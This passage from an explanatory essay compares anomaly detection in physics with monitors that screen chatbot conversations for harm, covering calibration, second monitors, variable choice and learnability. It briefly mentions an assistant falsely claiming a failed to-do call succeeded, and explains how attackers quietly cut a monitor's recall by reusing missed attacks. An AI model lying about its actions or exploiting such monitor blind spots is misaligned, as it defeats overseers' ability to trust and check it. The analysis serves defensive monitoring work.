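An airline could restrict its assistant to the narrow domain of bookings and have it decline everything else, which would probably make its traffic more predictable. But no instrument measures the subject of a conversation as a rain gauge measures rainfall. The airline would need another classifier to decide what counts as a booking request, and that classifier would make its own mistakes. A fraudulent booking would also fall inside the domain. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe". They also list, as an open challenge, estimating how often and how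 far a system will depart from the conditions its engineers designed it for.

### Data without the signal

Physicists get signal-free data from time slides, sidebands and simulations. Simulations are the least reliable of these. In their primer on statistics for machine learning, Grosso and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on simulated data may not generalise to real data. Itow and colleagues describe the problem in neutrino experiments, where differences between simulated and real data lead to systematic errors. Calibration measurements could expose these differences, but they don't cover every relevant energy and type of event.

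A chatbot operator can't stop harmful requests for a day to record a clean background. A few harmful requests in the calibration data have little effect on a lenient threshold, but they can make a strict one miss most harmful inputs. Suppose that 10 of a million calibration inputs are harmful, and that the detector scores every harmful input above every harmless one. The operator wants at most two false alarms per million, so a new input must rank in the top two against the calibration set to raise an alarm. A new harmful input has only an 18% chance of ranking first or second among the 11 harmful inputs.

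*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* proposes a remedy called Label-Trim, which requires little labeling. A person reads the highest-scoring calibration inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and removes only the anomalies. In the example, this would remove all 10 harmful inputs, and the detector would then catch every new harmful input.

Removing the top 50 inputs without reading them would also remove 40 harmless ones. The threshold would then be too low, and the false positive rate would be about 41 per million instead of two. Label-Trim also depends on the detector, because nobody reads the harmful inputs that it scores low.

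### A second instrument

LIGO's two detectors rarely glitch at the same moment, though a distant lightning strike could disturb both. Language models that read the same conversation are much less independent, as MOOD's five guard models showed.

A better second instrument might be one that doesn't read the conversation, such as the program's log, which records whether each function call succeeded. If an assistant says it added an item to a to-do list when the call failed, comparing its claim with the log would expose the lie, which MOOD's guard models almost never caught. The log doesn't help when the harm is entirely in the words, as with dangerous instructions.

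The operator could imitate LIGO's time slides by pairing the text score of one conversation with the log score of another, to estimate how often both scores are high by chance. The estimate would probably be too low, because a long conversation gives both monitors more chances to flag something odd. LIGO has a similar problem when stormy weather increases glitches at both sites.

### Inputs that someone has shaped to pass

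Attackers can lower a monitor's recall without changing its false positive rate. The false positive rate depends only on the threshold and on ordinary users. If a monitor flagged 0.05% of those users' inputs last month, and neither the threshold nor their behavior changes, it will flag 0.05% this month. Recall depends on the harmful inputs, which attackers choose, so they can abandon the ones that the monitor catches and keep using the ones that it misses.

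Suppose a monitor caught 95% of last month's attacks. This month, half of the attacks are copies of ones it missed, and the rest resemble last month's. Recall falls to 47.5%, but the operator is unlikely to notice. With 10 attacks and 500 false alarms per million inputs, the number of flags falls from about 510 to 505, which is much less than the chance variation of about 22.

Gravitational waves don't adapt to the searches that look for them. If an injection test shows that a search finds 79% of one kind of merger, it should find about the same share next year, provided the detectors are equally sensitive. Because attackers adapt, a monitor's recall on past attacks is better treated as an optimistic estimate of its recall on future ones. Red-teaming is more realistic because the testers also adapt, but its results depend on who the testers are, as Anthropic found.

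Attackers can influence the false positive rate if the operator takes calibration data from live traffic. They can't influence it much, however. If a calibration set contains n₀ ordinary inputs and n₁ attacks, the bound in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* implies that

false positive rate ≤ α × [1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)]

even if every attack has a low score. With a target α of 1%, the rate can rise to about 1.05% when attacks make up 5% of the set, and to about 2% when they make up half. Attacks with high scores are more damaging, because they raise the threshold and let similar attacks through. The bound also assumes that ordinary users haven't changed.

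### One input or many

Physicists can make a discovery without knowing which individual events are signal. In the earlier dijet example, a selection left 100 background events and 50 signal events, which is a 5-sigma excess. Each selected event still has only a one-in-three chance of being signal. If the excess is too small, physicists can wait for more data.

A chatbot monitor must often classify a single input before the user gets a reply. It can't wait for 50 similar requests if the first could do serious harm. Gravitational-wave astronomers also judge single events within seconds, but they have a second detector and a measured background.

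The operator can still search stored traffic for groups of unusual conversations. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe a method called SPARKER, which they tested on problems that include particle physics and the detection of intruders in computer networks. It works as follows:

1. Take a sample to inspect and a reference sample without anomalies, and turn every item into a list of numbers.
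2. Learn a function f(x) that estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at x. The function consists of a few bell-shaped bumps, which compete to cover different regions.
3. Measure how much better the bumps describe the inspected sample than the reference distribution does.
4. Repeat the procedure on many samples drawn from the reference, to find how often chance gives an equally large improvement. This gives a p-value.

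The bumps' positions show where the two samples differ, so reviewers would know which conversations to read first. However, the p-value applies to the whole sample, not to any single conversation. The method also needs a reference sample that is free of anomalies and otherwise follows the same distribution as the inspected sample. If many harmless users started a new kind of task, SPARKER would probably place a bump on those conversations too.

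### Who bears the cost of a flag

A false alarm does very little harm at CMS, but when a chatbot monitor raises one, the user may receive a refusal or a worse answer, or a stranger may read a private conversation.

An average false positive rate doesn't show which users get the false alarms. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who has 20 conversations a day with a chatbot would face one false alarm every 100 days. If the rate were 20% for conversations about virology, which are too few to affect the average much, a virologist who has 20 of them a day would face four false alarms a day. The Swahili test in MOOD showed how large such differences in false positive rates can be.

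Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set a measurable target, such as a certain recall at a certain false positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. For a chatbot, it would make sense to set separate targets for different languages and kinds of work. Operators can also limit the consequences of a flag by following it with a second check, as Anthropic does with its probe.

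### Rarity depends on the variables

Even with perfect data, "unusual" has no single meaning. Suppose that x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that someone records y = x² instead. The density of y is

p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

which is 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.56 at y = 0.81. A detector that uses 1/p as its score would rate the second value nine times as unusual as the first. But these values correspond to x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, and neither is rarer than the other. Squaring pushes small values together and spreads large ones apart, which changes the density.

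Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, show that this matters in particle physics. They used simulated dijet events and described each by the masses of its two jets, m₁ and m₂. Physicists often use the logarithms of the masses instead, which changes the density to

p(log m₁, log m₂) = p(m₁, m₂) × m₁ × m₂

Suppose the density is 10 for an event with two jets of 0.1 TeV and 1 for an event with two jets of 0.5 TeV. If we use the logarithms of the jet values instead, the densities become 0.1 and 0.25, so the first event now looks more unusual than the second. When the researchers selected the 1% most anomalous events with each set of variables, the two selections agreed on only about 20% of events.

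A change of variables can also hide a signal completely. In a simpler test, the background and signal followed bell curves centred on 0 and 1 respectively, and an autoencoder and a generative model both detected the signal reasonably well. When the researchers transformed the variables to spread the background evenly between 0 and 1, both detectors failed. After another transformation, both rated the signal as more ordinary than the background.

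A CWoLa classifier performed equally well with all three sets of variables. It learns a ratio between two densities, and a change of variables multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Ratio methods need enough signal events to learn from, so Kasieczka and colleagues still recommend density methods as a complement, and advise physicists to try them with several sets of variables.

### A perfect model is not enough

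One might hope that a better model of the data would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that it doesn't. Take any density p(x) and any positive score s(x) that stays above some minimum. In one dimension, define a new variable z that changes with x at the rate

dz/dx = p(x) / s(x)

The density of z is p(x) divided by this rate, so it equals s(x). A suitable choice of variable can therefore produce any ranking of the inputs by density, even though z contains the same information as x and the density model is perfect.

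The paper illustrates the problem with an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are different shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one or two are a particular dark grey. The black pixels vary in shade while the white ones are nearly identical, so the density is the same for both. A density method therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see, whereas most people would pick out the white ones as anomalies.

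Text consists of separate tokens, so stretching doesn't change its probabilities. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar problem arises in choosing which inputs to count as the same. Suppose users make one request 1% of the time, in 1,000 equally common wordings, and another 0.1% of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of the first request has a probability of 0.001%, so a detector that scores exact wordings would treat the first request as 100 times rarer than the second, although users make it ten times as often.

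Le Lan and Dinh suggest comparing p(x) with a second density for how anomalies might be distributed. The ratio of the two densities doesn't depend on which variables describe the data, but someone has to guess what the anomalies look like. A guard model makes such a comparison when it learns to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. This explains part of its advantage on familiar harms, and why it may miss harms unlike its training examples.

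### Whether learned activations can serve

Operators could let a neural network choose the variables, then measure distances between its activations. The Mahalanobis distance helps here because rescaling or rotating the activations doesn't change it. But each layer of a network also bends and stretches the data, so two layers can rank the same inputs differently. Le Lan and Dinh show that density rankings remain arbitrary even if a learned representation contains only the information relevant to the task. Grosso and colleagues also warn that the statistical properties of such representations are "poorly controlled".

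Some activations may still separate new inputs from familiar ones, but they are difficult to find in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests whether such activations exist in four image classifiers. The researchers used both ordinary and unusual images to find the most informative directions among the activations, then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This raised the area under the ROC curve by more than 0.10 on average.

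The developer of a real detector couldn't choose directions this way, because they would have no unusual images to learn from. The choice also didn't transfer. For one classifier, the 32 directions selected for one collection of unusual images made detection worse on images of textures and on photographs of plants and animals. These results come from image classifiers, but a developer who used known jailbreaks to select a language model's activations could easily make detection worse for a different kind of failure.

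### When detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ordinary data alone. Detection counts as learnable if one algorithm approaches the best achievable error as its training data grow, for every combination of ordinary and OOD data under consideration. The paper proves that detection isn't learnable if those combinations are unrestricted.

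One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can appear in both harmless and harmful conversations. Suppose a question appears in 1 of every 1,000 harmless conversations and 1 of every 10 harmful ones. Flagging it reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 1% of conversations are harmful. Ordinary training data don't show what share of conversations are harmful or how often the question appears in harmful ones, so collecting more of these data cannot settle whether to flag it.

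Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition, but that is unlikely to help in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming a minimum distance τ between ordinary and OOD inputs. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, because none can be that close. As training examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all ordinary inputs.

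If the ordinary inputs lie within a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise the detector still succeeds eventually, but there is no upper limit on how many examples it may need. Even the calculable number can be enormous, since dividing the ranges of just ten measurements into ten steps each gives 10 billion cells, and a language model has thousands of activations.

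Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is also learnable without a minimum distance between the two kinds of data if they don't overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly. For example, if the density of ordinary data falls gradually to zero at the edge of its region, few ordinary inputs lie near the edge, so a detector that draws the boundary slightly too tightly raises few false alarms.

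Researchers have suggested that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks often have favourable properties. For example, photographs of animals may be far from photographs of house numbers in a suitable representation. There is less reason to expect such separation in chatbot traffic, because harmful and harmless requests can overlap, as they do in computer security, and attackers have a reason to close any gap that exists.
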